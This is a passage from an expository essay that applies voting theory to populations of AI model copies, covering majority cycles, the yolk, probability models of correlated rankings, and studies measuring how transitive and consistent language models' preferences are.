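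Triangles also cause voting cycles when the options involve no gambles. Suppose copies have to choose two settings at once, such as how cautious to be and how much to spend. Each combination of settings is a point on a plane, and each copy prefers whichever option is closer to its ideal point. Political scientists call these Euclidean preferences.

When copies vote on one setting, the median copy's ideal beats every other option, but with two settings an unbeaten option requires a special arrangement of ideals, as Miller (2014) explains in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*. If the number of voters is odd and no two share an ideal, one voter's ideal must be the unbeaten point, and the others must form pairs whose members lie in exactly opposite directions from it. Charles Plott published this symmetry condition in 1967. Five copies meet it if one has its ideal at the centre of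 a square and the others have theirs at the corners. The majority then prefers whichever of two options is closer to the centre, so the group's preferences match those of the central copy. The condition fails if one corner copy's ideal moves even slightly off its diagonal.

McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that in more than one dimension a majority cycle can then generally be expected to include virtually every option. He had proved a version for Euclidean preferences in 1976. From almost any starting point, a series of majority votes can lead to almost any other, including points that every voter considers terrible. Many writers combine this result with one that Norman Schofield published in 1978 and call the pair the McKelvey–Schofield theorem, but Miller warns against conflating them. McKelvey's paths have to jump, while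 Schofield's result concerns continuous paths, which in two dimensions stay essentially within the area between the voters' ideals.

The proof uses median lines, which have no more than half of the ideal points on either side. In any given direction, the options that beat an option x are exactly those between x and its reflection in the median line at right angles to that direction. Unless all median lines meet at one point, each option has a reflection further from the centre than itself, and options just short of that reflection beat it. A sequence of options, each beating the one before, can therefore always move outward. Once it has gone far enough, the first option beats the latest one, which completes a cycle.

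The yolk, the smallest circle that meets every median line, limits how far a vote can move the outcome. Its radius, r, measures how badly the agents' ideal points fail Plott's condition. If x is at distance d from the centre of the yolk, any median line is at most d + r from x, because it has to meet the yolk. The mirror image of x across that line is at most twice as far from x, which puts it no more than d + 2r from the centre on the other side. One vote can therefore move the outcome outward by at most 2r. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, take this bound from earlier work by Ferejohn, McKelvey and Packel and extend it to k successive votes, after which the outcome is at most d + 2kr from the centre.

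Suppose three fine-tuned copies have ideals that form an equilateral triangle with sides of 0.01, on a scale where a move of 1 would be a drastic change of plan. The sides are median lines, and the yolk is the circle that touches all three. Its radius is 0.01/(2√3), or about 0.0029, so each vote can move the outcome at most 0.0058 farther from the centre. Moving the outcome from the centre to a distance of 1 would therefore take at least 174 votes.

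The real number of votes must be higher. Feld and colleagues note that with three ideals in an equilateral triangle, reaching certain points just under 4r from the centre takes at least three votes, although the bound would allow two. To keep gaining nearly 2r per vote, the path also has to swing back and forth across the centre, more widely each time. Near the end, a single vote would move the outcome by almost 2 but take it less than 0.006 farther from the centre. The copies would also have to choose consistently between options they consider almost equally bad.

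Inside the triangle, by contrast, a cycle takes only three votes. It arises when one option lies on each side of the triangle, a tenth of the way from one corner to the next, going round in the same direction. The three options are then about 0.001, 0.009 and 0.0095 from the first copy's ideal, and the same distances apply to the other copies in a different order. As a result, each option beats one of the others and loses to the remaining one. Shrinking the whole triangle to a thousandth of its size would leave every vote the same, because the cycle depends on the triangle's shape, but the copies would have less at stake.

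An analyst can therefore treat the three copies as one agent whose ideal is the centre of the yolk, with a known margin of error. When two options' distances from that centre differ by more than 2r, which is 0.0058 here, the majority always prefers the closer one, as the analyst would predict. The prediction can fail only when the difference is smaller. *Disenfranchisement in Spatial Voting Games* (2026) uses the centre of the yolk in much this way, to summarise where a population's votes are likely to end up, and acknowledges that no summary can be perfect.

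#### Larger populations

Adding copies usually makes the yolk smaller. *On the Size and Location of the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games* (Miller and Godfrey, 2008) brings together several computer simulations that scattered ideal points at random over a square with sides of 10. The yolk's average radius was 0.66 with 25 points, 0.44 with 75, and about 0.175 with between 701 and 1,001. If a thousand copies had ideals scattered over a square with sides of 0.01, the average radius would be about 0.000175, and the copies would need nearly 3,000 votes to travel a distance of 1.

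These simulations assume the ideals scatter around a single centre. Miller describes a case with 435 voters in two clusters, 218 on the left and 217 on the right. The yolk is much larger than it would be without the clusters, and it lies against the inner edge of the majority cluster rather than midway between the two. If one voter moves from the left cluster to the right, the yolk jumps to the other side. A developer who fine-tuned a model in two ways and ran about equal numbers of each version could create the same situation. The copies within each version might be almost identical, yet starting or stopping one or two of them could change what the population preferred.

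#### The uncovered set

Political scientists have also asked where votes are likely to end up, since in principle they could end up anywhere. One option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. The uncovered set contains the options that no other option covers. Feld, Grofman and colleagues, in *The Uncovered Set in Spatial Voting Games*, report earlier research suggesting that most reasonable voting procedures lead to outcomes in this set. The set always lies within 4r of the centre of the yolk. It also never contains an option that the voters would unanimously exchange for another, so for the three copies it lies within the tiny triangle between their ideals.

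Copies of a capable model may be good at predicting one another's votes, which would help keep them near the centre. McKelvey's long paths require each copy to vote for the option it prefers at every step, without considering later votes. According to Feld and colleagues, if the agenda setter must announce the agenda in advance and the voters plan ahead, the final outcome can be at most 4r further from the centre than the starting point, however many votes there are. For a start at the centre of the triangle, that limit is less than 0.012.

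Small differences between ideal points keep cycles small, but when copies divide computing power and each wants a larger share for itself, even exact copies can cycle over the entire amount. Epstein (1997), in *Uncovering some subtleties of the uncovered set*, calculates the uncovered set for voters who care only about their own share and finds that it includes nearly every division that wastes nothing. He concludes that predicting who gets what requires a model of the institutions that structure the choice.

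#### Rules that stop the drift

Several rules can stop a group from drifting even when its majority preferences cycle. One requires each new proposal to differ from the current one by some minimum distance. Feld and Grofman call this a "no-quibbling" constraint in *Stability induced by no quibbling*. With the three copies, a minimum of 0.006 would prevent any proposal from beating the centre of the triangle, since every proposal that can beat it lies within 0.0058 of it.

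The opposite rule, a maximum distance for each change, also limits how quickly a group can move outward. Feld and colleagues consider a limit of six times the yolk's radius, r. At a distance of 10r from the centre, a single vote can then move the group outward by less than a third of the usual maximum, and at 30r by only a tenth. They suspect, but have not tried to prove, that such a rule would eventually stop outward movement in two dimensions but not in three or more.

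Copies could also vote on one setting at a time. Each setting then ends at the median of the copies' preferred values, and no proposal to change just one setting can win. But the result depends on how the settings are defined. In the triangle, voting first on position along one side and then on distance from that side leads to its midpoint. Measuring from a different side leads to a different midpoint.

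Requiring a larger majority also works, but the required majority grows with the number of dimensions. With two dimensions, an unbeaten option always exists if proposals need more than two thirds of the votes to pass. The threshold is 90% with nine dimensions and 99% with 99. Copies that can differ in very many ways would need near unanimity to change their plans, so they would often be unable to do so.

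Without such rules, an odd number of copies can avoid the cycle only if all their median lines meet at one point, which requires an exact arrangement of the ideals. The five copies with ideals at the centre and corners of a square meet this condition, although no two of them share an ideal. Copies also meet it if more than half of them have precisely the same ideal, or if all the ideals fall on one straight line. Fine-tuned copies are unlikely to have any of these arrangements exactly, and even exact copies may not if their contexts differ. Missing them hardly matters for most practical purposes when the differences between copies are small and random.

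### A cycle that every copy shares

In all the examples so far, each copy has a ranking and the cycle appears only when they vote. A model may also choose inconsistently on its own. If it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, and all its copies do the same, the group makes each of these choices unanimously, so a completely homogeneous population has the strongest possible majority cycle.

A model could arrive at such choices by a method that looks reasonable. Suppose the firm in the earlier example gives every copy all three of its aims (low cost, speed and few complaints), and each copy prefers whichever plan does better on at least two. Plan A beats B on cost and complaints, B beats C on cost and speed, and C beats A on speed and complaints. Each copy's preferences then form a cycle like Condorcet's, with the three aims in place of his three voters.

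A second method that fails is to choose whichever plan is more likely to give the better result. Suppose three plans can each produce three scores with equal probability:

| Plan | Possible scores |
|---|---|
| A | 2, 4 or 9 |
| B | 1, 6 or 8 |
| C | 3, 5 or 7 |

Of the nine ways to pair a score from A with one from B, A's is higher in five. B's score is likewise higher than C's in five of nine pairs, and C's is higher than A's in five of nine. A model that followed this method would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, although every plan's average score is 5. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, call this pattern in the scores the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox. They designed pairs of lotteries around it and tested experimentally whether people's preferences over them cycle.

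The theorems about blocs and shared lines don't rule out cycles when the copies share an inconsistency, because they assume that each member has a ranking. A stricter voting rule doesn't rule them out either. When every member is consistent, a unanimity rule can never produce a cycle, because if everyone prefers A to B and B to C, then everyone prefers A to C. With a shared inconsistency, all the copies would agree to leave A for C, then C for B, then B for A. If each change uses up resources, they will have spent resources on all three changes and ended up back at A.

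Making the copies more alike cannot remove this cycle. Either each copy has to become consistent, or enough of them have to differ. For example, if one copy chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and a second makes the opposite choice on each pair, their votes cancel out. A third copy that ranks all three options then decides every pair, and the cycle disappears. How often real models choose in circles has to be measured.

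The sizes of the majorities can show where a cycle comes from. A copy that ranks the options consistently can support at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the three majorities in a group of such copies add up to at most 200%. The earlier group divided 40/30/30 reached that limit, with majorities of 70%, 70% and 60%. If a researcher found majorities of 80%, 80% and 60%, a total of 220%, at least 20% of the copies would have to be choosing in a circle themselves. A total of 200% or less would not prove that every copy was consistent, because some might be cycling in the opposite direction.

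## Probability models of voters whose rankings are correlated

To estimate how often majority preferences would form a cycle by chance, researchers assign a probability to each ranking, then draw a ranking for every voter. Their estimates range from almost never to almost always, depending on the probabilities they choose.

The most widely used starting point is impartial culture, in which every voter draws a ranking independently and every ranking is equally likely. With three options, three such voters produce a cycle in 1 in 18 cases (5.6%). This share rises with the number of voters and levels off at about 8.8%, a limit Guilbaud first calculated in 1952.

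*Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (Mossel, 2020) derives the probability of a cycle from how often two majority votes match. The three votes are A against B, B against C, and C against A, and a cycle arises when the first-named option wins all three or loses all three. If the votes were unrelated, this would happen a quarter of the time. But a voter with a ranking can never favour the first-named option in all three votes, or the second in all three. Four of the six rankings give different answers in the first two votes, and only two give the same answer. In a large population, any two majorities therefore match only 39.2% of the time. The three votes form three pairs, so on average 1.176 pairs match. Either exactly one pair matches or all three do, so all three match in (1.176 − 1)/2 of cases, or 8.8%. The consistency of individual voters thus removes about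 two thirds of the cycles that unrelated votes would produce.

The chance that some option beats all the others tends to fall as the number of options grows. Under impartial culture, *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) notes, this chance can be as low as 63% with seven options. The same paper cites simulations by Brandt and Seedig of 15 voters with ideal points in a space, where the chance fell from 98% with three options to 59% with 50. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, gives a formula under which three voters who rank 1,000 options at random have an overall winner only about 9% of the time. A few copies choosing among a thousand possible plans would have a similarly low chance if they had no common view of which plans were good. Sauermann doubts that the chance is so low for real groups, since some options are usually better than others and most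 people can see it.

### When impartial culture is the worst case

Many writers treat 8.8% as a pessimistic figure. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, proved them right for three options and a population growing without limit, provided that every voter draws from the same distribution of rankings and that this distribution has a transitive majority preference, with ties allowed. No distribution that meets these conditions produces cycles more often than impartial culture.

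The first step of their proof shows that cycles can persist as the population grows only when all three pairs are exactly tied. If the distribution favours A over B, even slightly, it must also favour A over C or C over B, because its majority preference is transitive. Each of the two possible cycles would then have to reverse one of these leads, which almost never happens in a large enough population. The second step shows that among the distributions with three exact ties, impartial culture gives the highest chance of a cycle. Tsetlin and colleagues conjecture that the result also holds for more than three options.

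The result also doesn't cover populations of a given size. Suppose each copy of a model has a 51% chance of ranking three options A-B-C, a 24.5% chance of B-C-A and a 24.5% chance of C-A-B. The distribution's majority preference is transitive because A-B-C has more than half the probability. But in 42% of populations of 101 copies, fewer than half the copies rank the options A-B-C, and the majority preferences form a cycle. With 10,001 copies, this happens about 2% of the time. Tsetlin and colleagues point out that for any given number of voters, a distribution of this kind can bring the chance of a cycle arbitrarily close to one half.

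Cycles can be much more likely when voters draw their rankings from a distribution whose majority preference is itself cyclic. Sauermann proved that for any number of options and any odd number of voters, an overall winner is least likely when voters draw with equal probability from the rotations of a single order, such as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Three voters who draw from these three rankings produce a cycle 22% of the time, and 101 voters do so 99.9% of the time. Her result refutes an earlier claim that cycles are most likely when voters are evenly split on every pair, since the expected majorities with these rankings are two to one.

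### A shared ranking with random noise

Copies of one model presumably have more in common than voters who choose their rankings at random. In the simplest probability model, each copy independently holds a shared ranking, A-B-C, with probability c, and otherwise draws one of the six possible rankings at random. A random ranking agrees with the shared one on any given pair half the time, so a copy agrees with it on that pair with probability c + (1 − c)/2 = (1 + c)/2 and disagrees with probability (1 − c)/2. With n copies, the option that the shared ranking favours has an expected lead of cn votes in every pairwise vote.

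Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that a sum of independent draws strays far from its expected value. It implies that the chance of a given majority vote going against the shared ranking is at most e^(−nc²/2). One of the two possible cycles requires C to beat A, and the other requires B to beat A, so the chance of a cycle is at most 2e^(−nc²/2). If c is 0.1, this bound is about 1.3% for 1,001 copies and less than one in a million for 3,001.

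A value of 0.1 is very low. Two copies picked at random would agree on a given pair of options only 50.5% of the time, compared with 50% for two voters under impartial culture. A researcher who compared copies two at a time would hardly notice that they had anything in common, yet a few thousand of them would almost never produce a cycle. The number of copies needed grows with the inverse square of c:

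| c | How often two copies agree on a pair | Copies needed to keep the bound below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.5% | about 43 |
| 0.2 | 52% | about 265 |
| 0.1 | 50.5% | about 1,060 |
| 0.01 | 50.005% | about 106,000 |

The bound is cautious, since a normal approximation puts the actual chance of a cycle for 1,001 copies with c at 0.1 below 0.1%. Tsetlin and colleagues give a similar figure: if one option leads by at least ten percentage points in every pair, 951 voters are enough to keep the chance of a wrong result at about 0.1% per pair. More options add pairs that could be reversed, but this matters little in a large population. With ten options there are 45 pairs, and the chance that 3,001 copies reverse any of them is at most about one in 70,000. When no pair is reversed, the population's majority ranking is also known, because it matches the shared one.

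A copy that departs from the shared ranking is probably more likely to swap two neighbouring options than to reverse the whole ranking. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (Caizergues, Durand and colleagues, 2025) studies the Mallows model, in which the probability of a ranking falls by a constant factor for each swap of neighbours that separates it from the shared ranking. If the shared ranking is A-B-C and each swap halves the probability, 38% of copies rank the options A-B-C and only 5% rank them C-B-A. The expected majorities are 67% for A over B, 67% for B over C and 76% for A over C. As the population grows, the chance that A beats both other options tends to 1.

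### Identical distributions that produce cycles

*Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles* (List 2001) examines the chance of a cycle among three options when the distribution of voters' rankings departs slightly but systematically from impartial culture. As the population grows, the share of voters with each ranking approaches that ranking's probability. The chance of a cycle approaches 0 if a group divided exactly according to those probabilities would have a transitive majority preference without ties, and 1 if such a group would have a cycle. Impartial culture is on the border between these two cases, which is why its figure of 8.8% is so unrepresentative.

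Very small changes in the probabilities of the rankings can determine whether a large population has a cycle. If one percentage point moves from C-A-B to A-B-C under impartial culture, A and B each lead C by two points. C then loses both of its pairwise votes in a large enough population, so no cycle can form, even though A and B are still tied with each other. If instead A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B have a probability of 17% each and their opposites split the remaining 49% equally, each pairwise vote in the cycle has an expected lead of two thirds of a percentage point. In a population of a million, that is about 6,700 votes, while chance typically moves the lead by only about 1,000, so a cycle is practically certain.

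The earlier 40/30/30 division has the same effect when the percentages are probabilities. Suppose each copy has a 40% chance of ranking the options A-B-C, a 30% chance of B-C-A and a 30% chance of C-A-B. Three copies cycle 22% of the time, 101 copies about 98% of the time, and 1,001 copies almost always. Adding copies makes cycles less likely when the copies share a ranking and differ only by random noise, but here it makes them more likely, because a small group can avoid a cycle by chance and a large group rarely does.

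A developer could produce this by giving each new copy one of three instructions at random, in those proportions. The copies would have the same weights and the same chance of receiving each instruction, so their rankings would have the same probability distribution, but the rankings themselves could still differ.

Suppose again that each copy holds A-B-C with probability c. Among the copies that depart from it, a proportion t divide evenly between B-C-A and C-A-B, and the rest choose a ranking at random. The expected share of votes for C over A is then (1 − c)(1 + t)/2. A large population cycles when this share exceeds a half, which happens when t is greater than c/(1 − c). This threshold is one ninth if c is 0.1 and about 43% if c is 0.3. Once c reaches 0.5, no value of t is enough. A weak common tendency therefore makes cycles unlikely when departures are random, but can fail to when they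 form a few opposing blocs. The figure of one in a million for 3,001 copies holds only if the departures are random.

List considers cyclic distributions less typical, because they must meet several conditions at once and because researchers have found few cycles in practice. Tsetlin and colleagues cite a calculation that if every division of a large population among the six rankings is equally likely, one in 16 produces a cycle. But copies given a few different instructions are more likely to form a few blocs than to divide at random.

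#### Mistakes that copies make together

The calculations so far also assume that copies draw independently, although copies with the same weights may well make the same mistakes. Caizergues and colleagues suggest a way to handle this dependence, based on a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. Roughly, if swapping any two voters leaves all the probabilities unchanged, the voters behave like independent draws once some hidden common factor is known. A researcher can calculate the chance of a cycle for each value of that factor and then average the results.

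For copies, the common factor might be the wording of a shared prompt. Suppose 95% of wordings lead the copies to draw their rankings from a distribution that leans towards A-B-C, while the other 5% lead them to draw from the 40/30/30 distribution. A large population will then cycle about 5% of the time. Adding more copies won't reduce this figure, because they all receive the same wording. Estimating the risk therefore requires varying the prompt as well as counting the copies.

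### Voters who influence one another

Copies that read one another's answers may change their own. Raffaelli and Marsili, in *A Statistical Mechanics Model for the Emergence of Consensus*, study voters who each start with a random ranking but also want to agree with the majority. A number ε between 0 and 1 sets how much weight a voter gives to conformity relative to its own ranking. They mention that people may conform because they want to be like others, because it makes life easier, or because they treat other people's choices as information. The last reason would apply to a copy that took another copy's answer as evidence about which plan was best.

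In a very large population, it is stable for everyone to vote according to their own ranking for any ε below 1, because random rankings nearly cancel out and leave no strong majority to join. But if ε is greater than a half, it is also stable for everyone to vote for the same ranking, because even a voter whose own ranking is the exact opposite does better by going along with the rest. Which state the population reaches depends on how its members adjust to one another.

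Raffaelli and Marsili then let voters choose with some randomness, which they describe using temperature. Atoms in a magnet tend to line up with one another, and heat disrupts this alignment. Here, temperature represents how random voters' choices are relative to the influence of other votes. At a high temperature, voters pay one another little attention. The equations use the inverse of temperature, β, so a higher β means voters follow one another more closely.

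Koehler and Mossel (2020), in *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem*, analyse the case in which voters have no rankings of their own and everyone influences everyone else equally. One can picture a process that picks a voter at random and has it draw a new ranking, with a slight tilt towards the average vote of the others, and then repeats this many times. When β is 0, there is no tilt, and the result is impartial culture. For three options and a population growing without limit, Koehler and Mossel proved that the chance of a cycle falls as follows:

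| β | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8% |
| 0.25 | 6.6% |
| 0.5 | 3.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.9% |
| above 0.75 | 0 |

The critical value is 0.75. Below it, the tilt is too weak to sustain a common leaning, so voters stay almost evenly divided on every pair, and the probability of a cycle levels off above zero as voters are added. Above it, a lead that arises by chance attracts enough voters to sustain itself, and the probability of a cycle shrinks exponentially as voters are added, much as it does with a shared ranking and random noise.

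The change at 0.75 also affects other voting rules. Koehler and Mossel consider rules that decide each pair of options using only the votes on that pair. Below the critical value, the chance of a cycle under any such rule does not shrink to zero as the population grows, unless the rule nearly makes one voter a dictator or nearly fixes some option at the top or bottom in advance. Above the critical value, ordinary majority voting is enough to make that chance shrink to zero. A designer therefore couldn't rely on a cleverer rule of this kind to avoid cycles among weakly connected copies.

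So copies that talk to one another could come to share a ranking even if training had not given them one. If they influence one another strongly enough that all adopt the same ranking, no cycle can occur, whatever the initial distribution of rankings. But an observer who had tested the copies separately would not know which ranking to expect. As Raffaelli and Marsili note, voters who care only about conforming can settle on any of the possible rankings. Copies with some leaning of their own would presumably favour one, though a chance early lead could still affect the result.

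#### More options can make agreement easier

Without influence between voters, cycles become more likely as options are added. Raffaelli and Marsili found that when influence is strong enough, the chance of a transitive majority preference first falls as options are added and then rises, eventually to 1. They explain that a voter with a ranking cannot change its answers on different pairs independently, so agreement on some pairs helps to bring about agreement on others. For voters who care only about conforming, they put the critical value of β at 3/(S + 1), where S is the number of options. This is 0.75 for three options, as in Koehler and Mossel's proof, but only 0.25 for 11. For more than three options, Koehler and Mossel proved that the transition occurs at or below this value, and conjectured that it occurs exactly there.

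This works only if each voter keeps a ranking while being influenced. Raffaelli and Marsili also let voters conform separately on each pair of options, even if their answers then form a cycle. Influence can then make a transitive majority much less likely. With three options, a population can agree on any of eight combinations of answers, of which six are rankings and two are cycles. With five options, only 120 of the 1,024 combinations are rankings. Voters with no initial leanings are equally likely to settle on any combination, so a quarter of strongly conforming populations would unanimously agree on a cycle with three options, and almost nine tenths would with five.

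How copies discuss their options could therefore matter as much as how readily they agree. Copies that exchange complete rankings, and still hold a complete ranking after changing their minds, resemble the voters in the first version of the model. Copies that debate plan A against plan B in one conversation and B against C in another, without checking that their answers are consistent, are closer to those in the second version.

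#### Conversation within small teams

The chance of a cycle also depends on which copies influence each other. Koehler and Mossel analyzed an extreme case where voters form pairs and each is influenced only by its partner. With three options, stronger influence first lowers the chance of a cycle from 8.8% to about 7.1%, when β is roughly 0.5, and then raises it back towards 8.8%. It rises again because two partners who always agree count as one voter. The population then behaves like an impartial culture with half as many members, and halving a very large population doesn't change the chance of a cycle.

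Koehler and Mossel expect something similar when a population is made up of a few close-knit groups with few links between them. Suppose a developer runs 1,100 copies in 11 equal teams, and the members of each team always end up agreeing, so the population has only 11 independent votes. If a team's final ranking leans towards a shared ranking no more strongly than a single copy's would, with c at 0.1, the population loses nearly all the protection against cycles that 1,100 independent copies would have had. Discussion might strengthen a team's lean by averaging out its members' errors, if the team followed its majority rather than whichever copy spoke first.

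### Samples and populations

In studies of voting, "social homogeneity" often has a broader meaning than sameness of rankings. In *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman (2002) use it to mean the degree to which members of a population share beliefs, knowledge, goals and preferences. They studied how well the majority preference of a random sample matches that of the population it comes from. They used eight national election surveys from the United States, Germany and France, each with three candidates or parties, and six subgroups of the French survey. For each survey and subgroup, they drew 10,000 random samples of each size they tested.

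Cycles were rare in every case. Samples with a transitive but wrong majority preference were always more common, and how common depended mainly on how close the closest pairwise vote was in the full survey:

| Survey | Smallest lead on any pair | Sample size | Samples with the survey's majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| French Communists, 1988 | 35 points | 9 | 95% |
| United States, 1996 | 14 points | 101 | 92% |
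| Germany, 1976 | 2 points | 2,000 | 81% |

Hardly any sample of these sizes contained a cycle. Among the French Communists, 53% had the same ranking, so it was also the group's majority preference. Only 8% of the German respondents had the ranking that was the majority preference in their country. A single German voter's ranking would therefore very likely have differed from the majority preference, even though that preference was transitive.

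The same applies to a researcher who tests a few copies to predict what thousands will do. Nine copies may be enough if they are as homogeneous as the French Communists, but 2,000 may not be if they are as divided as the German voters. Each batch of copies that a developer starts is also a sample from some distribution. If two batches of 2,000 copies were drawn from a distribution like the German one, each would look like a consistent agent, but their first choices would differ about three times in ten, even though the weights and the odds of each ranking were the same for both.

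Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation is a more serious problem than cycles when there are few options and the distribution of preferences is realistic. Their distributions are realistic for human voters choosing among a few well-known candidates, and they note that institutions and culture have often already narrowed such choices. AI agents may have to choose among many plans that nobody has narrowed down, and their instructions may lead them to disagree in ways that no electorate does.

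None of these models shows which distribution real copies follow. List calls it an empirical question whether cycles vanish more often than they become certain, and his evidence comes from people. A researcher would have to count how many copies hold each ranking, because the average rate of agreement does not show whether the exceptions cancel out. Asking 1,000 copies would measure the support for each option in a pair to within about three percentage points, enough to detect the 55% majorities that a c of 0.1 produces. The researcher would then have to repeat the count with different prompts and instructions, and after the copies had read one another's answers, because each of these can change the distribution.

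## Measurements of how alike and how consistent model preferences are

The appropriate probability model for copies of an AI model depends on how the copies actually choose. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who questioned one model at a time, with no contact between runs.

### Whether one model has a transitive ranking

For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which outcome the model would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B. They usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the two outcomes to cancel any bias towards the first or the second.

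The answers give a probability for each pair instead of a fixed choice. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a formula that treats each outcome's utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)), where Φ converts the fraction into a probability: 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 84% and 2 gives 98%. If the formula fits a model's choices well, the model has something close to a single ranking with random noise. The fit improved steadily as models became more capable. A single noisy ranking is also the simplest case for a population of copies, because cycles become rarer as the population grows.

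Mazeika and colleagues also sampled random sets of three outcomes and estimated how often a model's choices formed a cycle. A model that chose randomly between every pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time. The rate fell steeply as models became more capable, to below 1% for the largest. Because 500 outcomes contain about 20.7 million sets of three, even a 1% rate would mean about 207,000 cycles.

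The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices on average and 88.9% in the worst case, and the models passed checks for transitivity. The paper then used the fitted rankings in behavioural experiments, and its subtitle refers to "a utility-behavior gap". When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility only a little more than 60% of the time. A ranking obtained by questionnaire may therefore be an unreliable guide to what copies would work towards.

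#### Changes of wording and order

Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with other labels in place of A and B, and in the middle of long programming tasks. The utilities correlated highly across all these versions.

Other researchers have found much less stability. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) examines surveys of language models' cultural values. It reports that answers changed a great deal with question format and that prompts asking for a particular culture's perspective had erratic effects. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) covers 30 models that chose between short-term and long-term rewards in eight scenarios. Some models' preference for the long term changed by more than 20 percentage points between scenarios, while others' barely changed.

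The studies probably disagree partly because they varied different things. Translating a question keeps its meaning, whereas a new scenario gives the model something new to consider. Copies working on different tasks will mostly face different scenarios, so high correlations across translations are weak evidence that those copies would agree. But changing a question's format also keeps its meaning, and models evidently differ in how consistent they remain when the format changes.

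Some models answer "A" to certain questions whichever option carries that label, although the order of the options should never matter. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, which the format gives the model no other way to express. Their utilities fit much better when they averaged over both orders, which turns such answers into a 50–50 preference. If they are right, these choices matter little, but they can still form a cycle. Suppose copies of a model are indifferent between plans X, Y and Z and always pick the one listed first. If they are asked to compare X with Y, Y with Z, and Z with X, they will unanimously choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

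#### Cycles with identical weights and identical questions

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, treated the two orders of presenting each pair separately. They asked models which of two moral violations was worse, using violations of seven principles such as loyalty, fairness and care for people's physical well-being. Each model answered 12 sets of 21 pairs, one set for each combination of six severity levels and two orders. The five models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast. Wasson and colleagues did not need to ask any question more than once, because they could read the probability that a model assigned to each answer before it produced one.

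In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the more probable answer on every pair. The other 24 contained at least one cycle. Wasson and colleagues studied individual models, but their result is close to a count of majority cycles among exact copies. If thousands of copies received the same questions in the same order and answered independently, each option's share of the votes would match the model's probability of choosing it. The majority preferences would therefore cycle in those 24 sets, even though the copies had the same weights, instructions and wording.

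The contrast with Mazeika's figure of less than 1% is smaller than it looks. Seven options contain 35 sets of three, and a single cycle is enough to rule out a ranking. The 24 failures could therefore come from as few as 24 cycles among 2,100 sets of three, or 1.1%, although the true rate could be as high as 16%.

The model followed one ranking with a probability of at least 90% on every pair in only eight of the 60 sets, six of them from GPT-5.2. In those eight sets, two independent runs would agree on any given pair at least 82% of the time. In the earlier model of a shared ranking with random noise, a 90% probability corresponds to copies that hold the shared ranking with a probability of 0.8, which is more than enough to prevent cycles in a large population.

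Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking or the cycles in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's comparisons, physical harm went from the worst violation to the second least bad. All five models answered without reasoning first, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would make the choices more consistent.

Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets. Four of the five models then had transitive preferences, and all four put physical harm first and disloyalty last. They call this an artifact of averaging, because the averaged rankings matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. That caution is fair when describing a model's values. But in a population of copies spread evenly over the 12 conditions, the average equals the share of copies that would vote for each principle. Such a population would have no voting cycles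 if its copies came from any one of those four models, but several if they came from Llama 4. Anyone who tested the copies under only one condition would still have predicted the wrong ranking, just as a single German voter's ranking was a poor guide to the electorate's majority preference.

#### One ranking or several

A model's answers might vary because they come from a mixture of several rankings. Wasson and colleagues tested whether any such mixture could produce the model's probabilities, and only 13 of the 60 sets passed. One condition for passing is that the three majorities in a cycle add up to no more than 200%. The answers in the other 47 sets cannot be the votes of copies that each rank the options, so the theorems about blocs and shared lines don't cover them. At least 23 of those 47 sets still had a transitive majority preference.

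In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) take a more favourable view of mixtures. They had seven open-weight models compare 50 items in each of four areas: jokes, the populations of American cities, the half-lives of isotopes, and the people a runaway car might hit. They asked about every pair in both orders and in four wordings.

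Their first test used a stricter condition than transitivity. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. Random noise around a single ranking, of the kind Mazeika's formula assumes, can break this rule only through sampling error. Nearly every combination of model and area broke it by more than sampling error could explain. In this example, a model that picks A over C only 60% of the time breaks the rule, but its majority choices still rank the options A-B-C. Some violations were full majority cycles. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete.

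Chawla and colleagues then fitted mixtures of up to five noisy rankings. These mixtures generally predicted new choices at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains for half-lives and the runaway car. For the runaway car, Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking, while GPT-OSS 20B needed almost four. Several rankings also appeared in questions of fact. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Many copies would make the same mistakes of this kind, so the mistakes would not cancel out in a large population as random departures do.

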